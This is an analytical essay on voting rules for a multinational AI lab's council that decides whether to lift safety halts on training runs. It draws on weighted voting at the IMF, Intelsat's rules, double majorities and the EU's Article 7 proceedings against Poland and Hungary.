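In the jury calculation, a council that needs eight votes lifts about five times as many mistaken halts as one that needs nine, but still almost never lifts a warranted one. The eight-vote rule lets the council lift a halt when any one government withholds its vote. Article 7 of the EU treaty instead excludes a particular state, because the vote is about that state's conduct.

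Outvoting the lone government could be dangerous, because its experts may have found a flaw that the other eight missed. Instead of giving each government a veto, the treaty could let a single vote against an override delay the restart for 14 days while the others examined the dissenter's evidence. In the drug-discovery example, a government that withheld its vote to extract concessions could then threaten the other eight with a loss of only €56 million, compared with €800 million under unanimity.

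### Giving reasons for a "no"

A treaty could also count a vote against an override only if the government casting it explains in writing why it thinks the project is dangerous. The eleven governments ask for something similar in the EU. Where the EU already decides foreign policy by qualified majority, a government can still object for "vital and stated" reasons of national policy, and the eleven want governments to justify such objections clearly.

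A government could easily invent a reason for withholding its vote, since something about a frontier model is always uncertain. Somebody would then have to judge whether the reason was good enough. If a majority of the council were the judge, it could reject every objection, and unanimity would become majority rule. The safety authority would also be a poor judge, because it ordered the halt and would tend to accept any argument for keeping it.

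The duty would be more useful if each objecting government had to name the evidence that would change its mind. A government might write that it will support the restart if the model passes a repeat of the self-copying test, supervised by two outside laboratories. The treaty could then cancel the objection automatically if the model passes. A government withholding its vote to win concessions could still name a test that nobody can run, so independent evaluators would have to confirm that the test was feasible. If the government dropped its objection after getting a campus, before the test was done, everyone would know it had been holding out for the campus.

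## Double majorities and votes weighted by contribution

All the rules so far give each state one vote, whatever it pays. A government that covers half of a lab's costs is unlikely to accept one vote in nine, since eight partners that pay much less could then decide when the project restarts. Large funders therefore ask for votes in proportion to their contributions. Forethought's review of international organisations concludes that weighted voting makes powerful states more willing to join but leaves weaker ones more exposed to decisions that harm them. According to the review, the United States is not in the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because the other members refused to weight votes.

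Governments also resent weights that fall out of date. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its votes at the IMF and the World Bank did not keep pace. Many observers think this helped motivate China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds 26.4% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

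If votes are weighted only by financial contribution, the smaller funders may have no say over a restart that endangers them as much as anyone. A double majority is meant to protect both large and small funders by requiring an override to win a majority of votes weighted by contribution and a majority of states.

### Adding a second count

Suppose one of the nine states in the model council pays 44% of the lab's budget and the other eight pay 7% each.

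| Rule | Fewest states that can override | Fewest states that can block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of contributions | 2 | 2 |
| Two thirds of contributions | 5 | 1 |
| Two thirds of states | 6 | 4 |
| Two thirds of both | 6 | 1 |

If an override requires more than half of the votes weighted by contribution, the largest funder and one ally can override any halt or block any override. If it requires two thirds, the largest funder needs four allies to override a halt, but it can block an override alone because the other eight states hold only 56% of the weighted votes. Counting states as well raises the number of allies it needs to five but doesn't remove its veto.

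An override has to pass both counts, so a group can block it by defeating either one. Adding a count can therefore make an override easier to block, but never harder. In the council of the International Seabed Authority, for example, a decision needs two thirds of the 36 members and at least a tie in each of four chambers. Three of the chambers have only four members each, so three states voting no in one of them can stop a decision, while under the two-thirds rule alone it would take 13.

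If each state has one vote and an override needs six, five frivolous members cannot override a halt by themselves, and three holdouts cannot block an override. Adding a second count weighted by contribution does not increase the number of frivolous members the rule can withstand, but it lets the largest funder block an override alone.

In return, eight small funders can no longer restart a project against the wishes of the government that pays for nearly half of it and may host the datacentre. But a large contribution is poor evidence of good judgment. In the jury calculation, the best weights depend on how often each member is right. If each of the other eight is right 70% of the time, a member would have to be right 99.5% of the time to justify a vote worth more than six times one of theirs.

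### The four-state condition in the EU

The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, uses a double majority for most decisions. A proposal from the European Commission needs the support of at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Requiring both prevents a few large countries from deciding for everyone and many small ones from outvoting most of the EU's people.

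If these were the only conditions, any group of states with more than 35% of the population could block a proposal, and Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35%. The EU therefore requires a blocking minority to include at least four states, which Forethought explains as a way to deny the three largest members a joint veto. If only those three opposed a proposal, it would pass with the votes of the other 24 states, even though those 24 represent little more than half of the population.

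In the EU, a blocking minority must include at least four countries. No EU country has 35% of the population, so this condition matters there only against groups of two or three. In a lab where one funder pays 44% of the budget, it would prevent that funder from blocking an override alone. The funder would need three partners, and the governments that wanted the override could defeat the group by winning over any one of them.

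Four is too many for a council of nine, though. Once six states support an override, at most three can oppose it, so the contribution count could never block it. The table shows what happens with smaller numbers if an override still needs six of the nine states. It uses the earlier jury assumptions, with half of all halts mistaken and a cost ratio of 10.

| States needed to block on contributions | Mistaken halts lifted | Warranted halts lifted | Expected loss |
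|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 1.7% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 58% | 1.7% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 64% | 1.8% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 73% | 2.5% | 0.26 |

The rule in the last row is equivalent to a plain six-vote rule and has the lowest loss. Requiring three states to block an override has almost as low a loss, and it still gives the largest funder an advantage in return for its money, because it needs only two allies to block while any other state needs three. That looks like a fair offer to a government that will not join without weighted votes.

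The EU also raises the required share of member states from 55% to 72% when a proposal does not come from the Commission. A lab could similarly require five of nine votes when independent evaluators support lifting the halt and seven when they don't. These thresholds apply the EU's percentages to nine votes and round up.

### How 85% gives one member a veto

The IMF bases votes mostly on quotas, the permanent contributions that members make according to the size of their economies, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains. Changing the quotas or amending the IMF's founding agreement takes 85% of the votes. The United States holds 16.49%, enough to block either change, and no other country can do so alone. The National (2026) notes that the US also has an effective veto at the World Bank.

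The United States has a veto over IMF decisions that need an 85% majority because it holds more than 15% of the votes. In general, a threshold of *q* gives a veto to every member whose share of the votes is larger than 1 − *q*, which is 25% under a three-quarters rule and a third under a two-thirds rule. Drafters therefore can't tell how strict a weighted threshold is until they know the shares, and the shares will change as members join. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US has let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto over major decisions. A lab's largest funder might likewise give up votes readily as long as it kept its veto.

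Waiting for one member can take years. After the IMF's governors passed a quota reform, the US Congress took more than five years to approve it and supply the missing votes, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. The governors approved another increase, of 50%, in 2023, and Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that it was still waiting for Congress. The IMF's page on the United States, which includes forecasts from July 2026, still lists the old US quota.

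The US government doesn't seem to be using that second delay to win concessions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April that the US remained committed to a "strong, quota-based" IMF, according to The National. But a lab's partners would lose as much from a slow legislature as from a government bargaining for a concession. The treaty should let ministers vote on an override without asking their parliaments first.

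The 85% rule also limits what the United States can get done. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites earlier work by Leech, who found that US power at the IMF is much greater than its share of the votes but falls steeply as the threshold rises. Leech measured power by how often a member's vote would decide the result. At a high threshold, many small groups can also block a decision, so US support is less often enough to pass it. A large funder should prefer a low threshold if it mainly wants to restart projects and a high one if it mainly wants to stop them.

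### A project in which one state holds 52%

Forethought's January 2026 proposal goes further than the IMF. It gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founding members a combined 15%. It reserves 10% for countries in good standing, which include non-members that agree not to train frontier models. Later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies that buy shares get none.

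Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Forethought argues that this makes decisions quick and is needed to get the US to join. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The list of major decisions includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the project's agreements. Lifting a halt on a training run is not on the list, so on one reading the US could do it alone, even if the safety authority and all eight partners objected.

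The draft treaty could also be read the opposite way. It requires a supermajority to agree on a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for training more capable models. If the safety authority ordered a halt under that policy, the partners could argue that lifting the halt changes the policy and needs the same majority. Naming overrides in the list of major decisions would prevent a dispute during a halt about which majority is required.

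If lifting a halt were a major decision, the United States could block it alone, because all other equity holders together have at most 48% of the votes, well short of two thirds. (This assumes that the US votes even when the halted project is its own.) Four founding members could also block an override, since only five would be left to support it. The US would therefore need five partners to restart a project.

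Forethought's summary of the proposal includes the condition about founding members, but the draft treaty text requires only two thirds of the votes. The protection this gives depends on the voting base, which the draft doesn't define.

| Equity included in the voting base | US share of the votes | What the US needs to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 points from others |
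| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 8.9 points from others |
| All except the 23% for sale, if companies buy it | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founding members' 67% | 77.6% | Nothing |

The same clause could require the consent of nearly every founder or of only the US. In the first row, the US and the eight other founders together hold 67%, barely more than the 66.7% they need. If nobody else has votes yet but unsold and reserved equity still counts in the base, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block an override, and the eight hold an average of 1.9 points each. In the last row, the US can lift a halt alone.

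Restoring the condition about founding members would fix the worst of this, because the US would need five other founders under any voting base. Those governments would also have less to gain from a launch. Suppose launching the halted model early would earn €100 billion, shared among members in proportion to equity. The US would receive €52 billion and the average partner €1.9 billion, but an accident might harm them equally.

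Those partners would also be cheap to persuade. The US could double the profits of five of them for €9.4 billion and keep more than €42 billion. If all nine governments fear a rival, the second count adds no protection, because each already wants the restart. A double majority therefore protects well against one powerful member acting alone, but much less well when members share a motive for restarting or can pay one another to vote for it.

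Another Forethought safeguard works like a second count. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model's weights and give every founding member a part, so that at least two thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them. If a halt locked the weights, the US alone could not restart that model, whatever its share of the votes, but it could still start training a new one from scratch.

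### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought based its plan, began with an even more dominant member. In 1964 its founders weighted votes by expected use of the satellites, estimated from telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive at most 17% in total, so the US share could never fall below 50.5%.

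The US still could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%, which required at least some European support, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so Europe could delay a launch for 60 days but could not prevent one that the other members wanted.

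These rules limited the US's power to act but not its power to block decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, also dealt with blocking. It capped each governor at 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the voting rules, gives two ways to pass a substantive decision without unanimity. The decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes they held.

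A US governor with the full 40% could still defeat a decision on the first count, because the other governors held only 60%. To defeat it on the second count, the US also needed three other governors to withhold their votes. If only two did so on a board of 20, the other 17 could outvote the three of them. The quorum rule had the same exception, so the US couldn't stop a meeting by staying away.

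Intelsat and the EU both require at least four members to block a decision, but Intelsat's version makes decisions easier to pass. In the model council, with the largest funder capped at 40%, Intelsat's version would let that funder and any four other states lift a halt, or any six states without that funder. A lab worried about frivolous overrides should always require six states and use the exception only to limit blocking.

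Intelsat also had a procedure for disputes over how to classify a decision, which Forethought's list could lead to. The chairman decided whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule the chairman. Each governor had one vote on this, so the largest member could not use its voting weight to classify an important decision as a minor one.

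The United States accepted all this even though it could have blocked the new agreement. The agreement took effect only when two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the quotas, had joined, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). But the US had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, in exchange for a quick start on favourable terms. It expected its technological lead to shrink, and wanted control mainly over early choices such as the type of satellite.

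Forethought's draft treaty makes a similar promise. It is meant to be interim, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. A country that hosts half of the first AGI's datacentres might be in a stronger position by then, and Forethought acknowledges that the US may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. The smaller members would be safer with a limit on blocking in the first treaty than with a promise to negotiate one later.

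### Partial weights and founders' votes

CFG's blueprint for a European lab would weight votes only partly by investment and require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. It leaves the proportions open, though they affect who can lift a halt. Suppose the model council distributes half of the votes equally and half by contribution. The funder that pays 44% then has 27.6% of the votes, and each of the others has 9.1%. The other eight together have 72.4%, so they can lift a halt without the largest funder under a two-thirds rule but not under a three-quarters rule.

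With a two-thirds threshold, this single count requires at least six states to lift a halt and at least two to block the override. A double majority with a two-state blocking condition could produce the same numbers, but the single count is simpler. But under the single count, the largest funder would regain its veto if it raised its contribution to 56% of the budget, which would give it just over a third of the votes.

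For strategic decisions, such as admitting new members, CFG suggests requiring supermajorities of both the full membership and the founding members. This would protect the founders from newcomers who might later outnumber them. At first, every member is a founder, so the two counts are identical and the founders' count adds no protection. It would also do little to limit a dominant founder unless each founder had one vote.

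CFG has no rule for overriding a halt. An independent expert board would propose major decisions about scaling and release for CFG's council to approve. If a restart counted as one of these decisions, the council could vote on it only after the board had proposed it, so the council could not override the board to restart.

### What the largest funder can demand

A veto held only by the largest funder may be worse than one held by every member. Under unanimity, a government that demands a research campus in exchange for its vote today knows that another can do the same to it next year, which gives it some reason for restraint. If only the largest funder can block alone, the others cannot threaten to do the same. They also depend on its money, so they will hesitate to punish it in other ways.

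However, the largest funder often has more to lose from a halt. Suppose the nine states in the drug-discovery example split the €900 million loss from the mistaken halt in proportion to their founders' equity in Forethought's plan. The US would then lose about €700 million by waiting, and the other eight would lose about €200 million combined. The eight would pay the US at most €200 million for its vote, and they could reasonably expect it to give in first.

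This makes hostage-taking less likely over a commercial project, but not over one that matters more to the smaller members. If the halted model would protect hospitals from cyberattacks, and the US already had good defences, the US could wait with little harm to itself while its partners' losses mounted. Its equity would not give it a reason to stop, because the model's main benefit would be security rather than profit.

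Requiring three states to block an override would considerably weaken a rich state's position. That state would have to find two allies and keep both, while six governments that wanted the override would need to win over only one of the allies. It could outbid the six for an ally's support, but it would then be spending money to keep the project halted instead of gaining a concession for letting it resume.

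Physical control of datacentres might still give the largest member an advantage that no voting rule can remove. In Forethought's plan, half of the project's computing power is in the US. If the other eight governments outvoted the US and lifted a halt, they might be able to restart the model only in the datacentres outside the US.

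## Excluding an accused state from the vote: Article 7 of the EU treaty

Weighted votes and double majorities limit what a powerful member can do with its vote. A treaty can also bar a member from voting when it has an obvious interest in the result. For example, under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, members can suspend some of a country's rights for seriously breaching the EU's basic values, and the accused country cannot vote on the matter. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, but neither case has produced a finding against the accused government.

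### From a warning to a suspension

The values that Article 7 protects include democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* has three stages, each with its own threshold. According to the Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures*, suspending a member's rights is a last resort.

At the first stage, the Council, where national ministers meet, can find a clear risk of a serious breach. One third of the member states, the European Parliament or the European Commission must first propose the finding. The Council then hears the accused government, and the finding needs Parliament's consent and the votes of four fifths of the Council's members. The finding carries no penalty, though the Council can add recommendations.

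In the second stage, the heads of state or government in the European Council must agree unanimously that a serious and persistent breach exists. Parliament must consent again, but only the Commission or one third of the member states can propose the finding. The text does not require a finding of risk first.

Once the European Council has found a breach, the ministers can vote by a qualified majority to suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote in the Council. The country must still meet its obligations. The suspension stands until the ministers vote, again by a qualified majority, to change or end it.

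Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) bars the accused state from all these votes. For the proposal and the four-fifths vote, it also excludes that state from the total used to calculate the threshold. With 27 members, that total is 26. Four fifths of 26 is 20.8, so a finding of risk takes 21 votes. If the accused state were counted in the total, the finding would take 22.

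As with constructive abstention, members who attend and abstain do not prevent the finding of a breach, so a government that wants to protect the accused state has to vote against the finding openly. This makes protecting the state more embarrassing, but it adds little embarrassment for a government that has already publicly promised to do so.

A chart by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, gives the qualified majority for the suspension itself as 72% of the participating states, or 19 of the 26, with 65% of their population. Suspending a country's vote thus takes fewer governments than finding a risk that it will misbehave, but the step between the two is harder because it requires a unanimous decision.

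| Stage | Votes needed without the accused state | Allies it needs to block the decision | Allies it would need if it could vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a breach | 21 of 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Serious and persistent breach | No vote against | 1 | 0 |
| Suspension of rights | 19 of 26 | 8 | 7 |

The last row counts only states. A few large countries could also block a suspension because they hold more than 35% of the population.

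At every stage, excluding the accused state raises the number of allies it needs by exactly one. The unanimous stage would be absurd if the accused could vote, since it could veto the finding against itself. Because it is excluded, it needs one ally among the other 26 governments. If each of the 26 has only a 5% chance of voting against a justified finding, independently of the others, the chance that none does is about 26%. In a council with eight other members, it would be about 66%.

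### How Poland and Hungary protected each other

The Commission began the first Article 7 case, against Poland, in December 2017. Over two years, the Polish government had passed more than a dozen laws that the Commission believed put the courts under political control. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had said in January 2016 that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland.

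Parliament started the case against Hungary in September 2018 over concerns that included the independence of judges, corruption and academic freedom. Poland's government promised to vote against any sanctions, so each accused state could now count on the one vote it needed to block the process at the unanimous stage.

Hungary also challenged the way Parliament had counted its own vote, which was 448 to 197 with 48 abstentions. Parliament needed two thirds of the votes cast. It left out the abstentions, which put the share in favour at 69%. Including them would have lowered the share to 65%, and the vote would have failed. The EU's Court of Justice upheld Parliament's count in 2021.

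Ministers questioned both governments at hearings over several years but never voted on whether there was a clear risk of a breach. The mutual promise can't fully explain this. The EU still had 28 members when the two cases began, and a finding of risk required votes from 22 of the other 27. Poland would have needed five allies besides Hungary to block it. Other governments may have sympathised with the accused or worried about becoming the next target.

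Ministers may also have seen little point in a first finding when they knew the second would fail. A failed vote would have let the accused government claim that it had been cleared. Article 7 says that the Council "may" make a finding and sets no deadline, so ministers could leave the question open indefinitely. The unanimity rule may therefore have weakened the first stage too, even though that stage did not require unanimity, but nobody can tell how ministers would have voted.

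A new Polish government took office in December 2023, and the Commission closed the Polish case the following May. The change of government left Hungary without Poland's protection, but in January 2024 Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would never agree to punish a country for defending its sovereignty. Parliament urged the European Council that month to consider whether Hungary had committed a serious and persistent breach, but neither the Commission nor a third of the member states made the required proposal.

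### Proceeding against both at once

Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law, argued in 2016 that the EU could sanction Poland only if it also acted against Hungary. Acting against both, she argued, would break the pact by stopping each country from voting on the other.

An accused state is excluded from the vote because nobody should judge their own case. The same principle can be used to argue for excluding Hungary and Poland from the votes on each other. Hungary was not formally judging itself when it considered Poland's conduct, but its interest in the case was nearly as strong as Poland's. A finding against Poland would have set a precedent for Hungary and might have deprived it of Poland's protective vote. If both countries had sat out both votes, the other states could have decided each case.

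The main obstacle to excluding a second state is the wording of Article 354. It excludes "the Member State in question", which most naturally means one state per case. Supporters have to argue that the rule's purpose should outweigh its wording, or that two linked cases are really one. A court might accept that, but governments would be removing a vote without clear permission from the treaty, in a dispute about respect for the law.

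The EU could not suspend the votes of Hungary and Poland one at a time, because suspending either country's vote required a unanimous finding against it, which the other had promised to block. Even if the EU had suspended one country's vote, that country might still have been able to block a finding against the other. Article 7 expressly mentions votes in the Council, but the European Council makes the finding of a breach. The Council of the EU states that a suspension can cover votes in both bodies, but a suspended government would probably dispute this.

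A broader exclusion would also be open to abuse. Nine governments can start a case under Article 7. If a country lost its vote on other countries' cases as soon as it was accused, those nine could accuse a tenth just to keep it from voting. One remedy would be to exclude a country from other cases only after four fifths of the Council had found a clear risk in its own. But ministers never held that vote on Poland or Hungary, so this rule would not have excluded either country.

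Joint proceedings also work only if no other state will vote to protect the accused states, and Fico's promise suggests that this is a poor assumption. Excluding two states from a unanimous vote, like excluding one, means that the accused need one outside ally to block the decision instead of none.

Mutual protection could arise in a joint lab when the safety authority halts several projects at about the same time. In the earlier example, five of nine states agree to vote for one another's overrides. If the treaty excludes each state only from the vote on its own project, eight states vote each time, and the four from the pact need one more vote for a simple majority. Excluding all five from all five votes removes this conflict of interest, but it leaves only four states voting, and three of them can restart any of the projects.

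### Acting by qualified majority

In December 2022, EU governments eventually penalised Hungary by suspending €6.3 billion of its EU funding under a regulation that protects the budget from breaches of the rule of law. The decision required an ordinary qualified majority. Hungary was allowed to vote, but it could not block the decision without at least three other countries.

This comparison suggests that the threshold mattered more than the exclusion. The EU acted under the budget rule, which let the accused state vote but required only a qualified majority. It never reached a finding under Article 7, which excluded the accused state but let a single ally block the decision. The comparison isn't a clean test, since governments are probably more willing to withhold money than to suspend a state's vote. The budget rule also covers only breaches that put EU money at risk, which are easier to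 document than a general decline in democracy.

Hungary still influenced the result. The Commission had proposed suspending €7.5 billion, and the governments settled on the lower figure while Hungary was blocking an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine. A government that can't block one decision can still bargain with its vetoes over others, and excluding it from a single vote doesn't remove that power.

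For a joint lab, the closest parallel to Article 7 is a halt that lapses unless the council votes to keep it, because the concerned state then wants the vote to fail. Suppose the treaty excludes the concerned state but requires the other eight to vote unanimously to keep the halt. A single friendly government could then end it. That government might have no opinion on the project but expect the same favour when the safety authority halts one of its own. If six of the eight votes were enough to keep the halt, the concerned state would need three friendly governments to end it.

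In the EU, however, if 19 governments were enough to find a breach, a country that most of the others merely found annoying would be more likely to lose its rights. Article 7's drafters had some reason to require near-complete agreement before other members could suspend an elected government's voting rights. This worry is weaker for a halt, which stops one project and leaves the affected state's other rights intact.

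### Hungary after Orbán

The Article 7 case against Hungary was still open when Péter Magyar's government took over after Orbán's defeat in April 2026. Euronews' *MEPs on track to end Article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) reported in September that members of the European Parliament were on course to close the case. They planned to send a mission to Hungary in October to assess the new government's progress, and a final decision was expected in early 2027.

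Some in Parliament want to close the case against Hungary now. In *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group argues that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values and praises the government's reforms. The group is not neutral, since Magyar's party belongs to it. The case remains formally open in December 2026, more than eight years after it began.

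In both countries, voters replaced the accused government before the Council had held any vote. EU pressure may have contributed, especially the frozen money, but the elections had many causes. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether losing its vote would have made a government change course, though they do show how long an accused state can keep all its rights under this procedure. In a fraction of that time, a halted training run would have lost most of its value, and a dangerous model left running could have done its damage.

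### Suspending the votes of new members

The EU plans to admit more countries, and some governments want to avoid repeating their experience with Hungary. France, Germany and the Netherlands fear a new member could change government after joining and start blocking policies, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026). In a 2025 document quoted in CEP's *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026), the Commission had already called for stronger safeguards against backsliding in future accession treaties. An accession treaty sets the terms on which a country joins, so it can include conditions that existing members never accepted for themselves.

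On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed letting other EU countries suspend a new member's voting rights during its first 15 years if it stopped respecting the EU's values, as Reuters' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* (2026) reports. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) adds that this "institutional safeguard" is for the most serious cases. For lesser problems, the Commission would extend the period for using narrower safeguards in areas such as the internal market and justice. An informal Commission paper with draft legal texts followed, according to The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026).

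Luke Dimitrios Spieker, a legal scholar who opposes the clauses, describes them as a discounted Article 7 for latecomers, with a much broader scope and "much lower thresholds". Whether states can still protect one another depends on how far the threshold falls. For example, if Montenegro joined as the 28th member and faced suspension under the qualified majority used in Article 7's last stage, 20 of the other 27 governments would have to agree, so it would need eight allies to block the suspension. If Albania, Moldova and Ukraine joined as well, it would need nine. At most three of those allies could be fellow newcomers, so the other six would have to be current members.

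Under unanimity, by contrast, any two newcomers could protect each other as Poland and Hungary did. Enlargement would make this easier, because every new member is another potential ally.

The clauses' broader scope, however, makes them easier to misuse. According to Díez Sánchez (2026), in *Wider Always Meant Unequal*, they would cover breaches of "sincere cooperation" as well as serious breaches of the EU's values. Sincere cooperation is the duty of members to help carry out the EU's tasks and not to undermine its aims, which is much vaguer than a duty to keep judges independent. If a government repeatedly used its veto, the other members might call that a failure to cooperate and remove its vote because they disliked how it voted. A clause meant to stop governments from using vetoes to extract concessions could therefore also suppress honest disagreement. A lower threshold is safer when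 the grounds for using it are narrow and easy to check.

According to Alfapress' *EU prepares for enlargement, analysis by REL*, Germany, France and the Benelux countries wanted the EU to discuss temporary limits on the votes of all new members, especially on matters that require unanimity, such as foreign policy and the EU's long-term budget. Unlike a suspension under Article 7, these limits would apply from the start, so nobody would have to prove a breach and no ally could block the decision, but they would also restrict countries that had done nothing wrong.

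### Whether newcomers can face a lower threshold

Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, objects that the clauses violate the equality of member states and the equality of EU citizens that underlies it. If the governments of Hungary and Montenegro took over their courts in the same way, one friendly government could block the suspension of Hungary's vote but perhaps not of Montenegro's. Montenegro's citizens would then live under EU laws that their government had no vote on, while Hungary's government kept its vote. Spieker also doubts that an accession treaty can create a separate, easier procedure for suspending votes. Such a treaty may "adjust" the existing treaties to make room for a new member, and the new procedure may go beyond an adjustment.

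Díez Sánchez replies that enlargement has always produced lasting inequalities between older and newer members. Some remain, and the EU's Court of Justice has endorsed some of them. For example, workers from eight of the countries that joined in 2004 waited up to seven years for full access to some older members' job markets. Denmark may stay out of the euro permanently, but the countries that have joined since 2004 had to commit to adopting it.

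The reply convincingly answers the claim that all members have always had the same rights, but it is weaker as a defence of unequal voting rights. CeSPI, an Italian research centre, notes that earlier safeguard clauses covered the internal market, economic matters and judicial cooperation during the first three years after accession. A government that loses market access, unlike one that loses its vote, can still vote on new laws and oppose unfair treatment. A 15-year period is also five times as long as the earlier one. But the clause would take effect only after a breach, so a country that kept its commitments might never be affected by it.

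The inequality arises partly because lowering the threshold for current members would require amending Article 7, and all 27 would have to consent, including any government that expects to be accused. The stricter rule is easier to impose on countries that want to join.

The governments have not settled the matter. Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers* (2026) reported in October that they were divided over both the 15-year period and the possible loss of votes, with Montenegro as the test case. By mid-November they were considering a shorter period, according to Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026).

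The founders of a joint lab could avoid this dispute by accepting the same exclusion rule for themselves before anyone knows whose project the safety authority will halt first. If they applied it only to later members, it would probably miss the most important cases, since the founders are likely to run the largest projects. Any founder with a halted project would also have a reason to resist extending the rule to the founders.

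## Excluding the state whose project is halted

A state accused under Article 7 would use its vote to block the finding against it. In a joint lab where halts stand until the council lifts them, the state whose project is halted would instead vote to lift the halt, so an override would need one fewer vote from the other states. Excluding that state removes its vote, but whether this makes an override harder depends on the threshold and on whether the state still counts toward the total used to calculate it.

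The table shows how many votes an override needs from the other eight states in the model council, assuming the state whose project is halted votes for the override whenever it can.

| Rule | Concerned state votes | Excluded, base of eight | Excluded, base of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Three quarters | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Unanimity | 8 | 8 | Impossible |

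In a council of nine, excluding the concerned state leaves a base of eight. An override then needs one more vote from the other states under a simple majority or two thirds, but not under three quarters. Three quarters of nine rounds up to seven and three quarters of eight is six, so the threshold falls by one, which offsets the loss of the concerned state's vote. Across councils of different sizes, exclusion adds an average of 1 − *q* votes at a threshold of *q*, which is a third of a vote at two thirds and a quarter at three quarters. Because thresholds are rounded up to whole votes, exclusion adds either one vote or none in any given council. In a council of eight, it adds a vote under three quarters but not under two thirds. An exclusion clause could therefore stop having any effect when a lab gains or loses a member.

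If the threshold is still calculated from nine members, excluding the halted state has the same effect as a no vote from it. Under every rule, an override then needs one more vote from the other eight members than if that state had voted yes. Unanimity would require nine votes from eight voters, so a careless drafter could make overrides impossible.

Suppose, in the jury calculation, that the concerned state always votes to lift and each of the other eight is right 70% of the time. Under a two-thirds rule in which everyone votes, the council lifts 81% of mistaken halts and 5.8% of warranted ones. Excluding the concerned state and shrinking the base to eight reduces these figures to 55% and 1.1%. If half of all halts are mistaken and lifting a warranted halt is ten times as bad as keeping a mistaken one, the exclusion cuts the expected loss from 0.39 to 0.28. Under a three-quarters rule, the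 expected loss is 0.28 whether the state votes or is excluded and the base shrinks. If the state is excluded but the base stays at nine, the three-quarters rule requires seven of the eight voters to agree, so the council lifts only 26% of mistaken halts and the expected loss is 0.38.

Where excluding the state means an override needs one more vote from the other members, it also reduces by one the number of holdouts the council can tolerate, as a higher threshold would. But exclusion has the advantage of applying only to the member with an obvious bias. It also leaves that member with no vote to trade, although the member can still pay others for their votes.

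The results are reversed when the council votes on keeping a halt. The concerned state would then withhold its vote, as in Article 7. With a base of eight, exclusion raises the number of allies it needs to end the halt from two to three under a three-quarters rule, and from none to one under unanimity. It still needs four allies under a simple majority and three under a two-thirds rule. With a base of nine, exclusion has no effect under any of the rules, because a missing vote counts the same as a vote against.

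### Whose project it is

All nine members own the lab, so it isn't obvious whose project the safety authority has halted. It could belong to the state that hosts the datacentre, the one that pays most of the budget, or the home state of the company that trains the model.

A reasonable test for excluding a state from the vote is whether it would gain something from the restart that the other members would not. The host state gets jobs and tax revenue from a restart, but it is also the most exposed to a fire or an attack on the site, so it has reasons to vote either way. The largest funder earns more than the other members, but its profit is of the same kind. The contractor's home state probably has the clearest conflict of interest, because its industry gains skills and orders that the other members don't share.

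If three different states fill these roles, excluding all of them leaves six voters. Two thirds of six is four, but a 4–2 vote makes it only 5.4 times as likely that the halt is a mistake, which is too little when a wrongful override is ten times as bad. The council would need five of the six. If the treaty instead fixed the threshold at six votes, each remaining state would have a veto, so a rule meant to prevent frivolous overrides would make it easier for one state to hold out for concessions. It is better to exclude one state, or two at most.

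In some labs the same state would be the host, the largest funder and the home of the contractor. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, according to Forethought. Forethought's plan for an AI project would make the US the main host and largest funder, and would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Excluding the concerned state would therefore keep the US out of almost every override vote.

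The treaty could require the council to name the concerned state when it approves a project, before anyone knows whether the project will be halted. For a flagship model that every member funds and several host, the council might name no state, and the ordinary threshold would have to be high enough to suffice without an exclusion.

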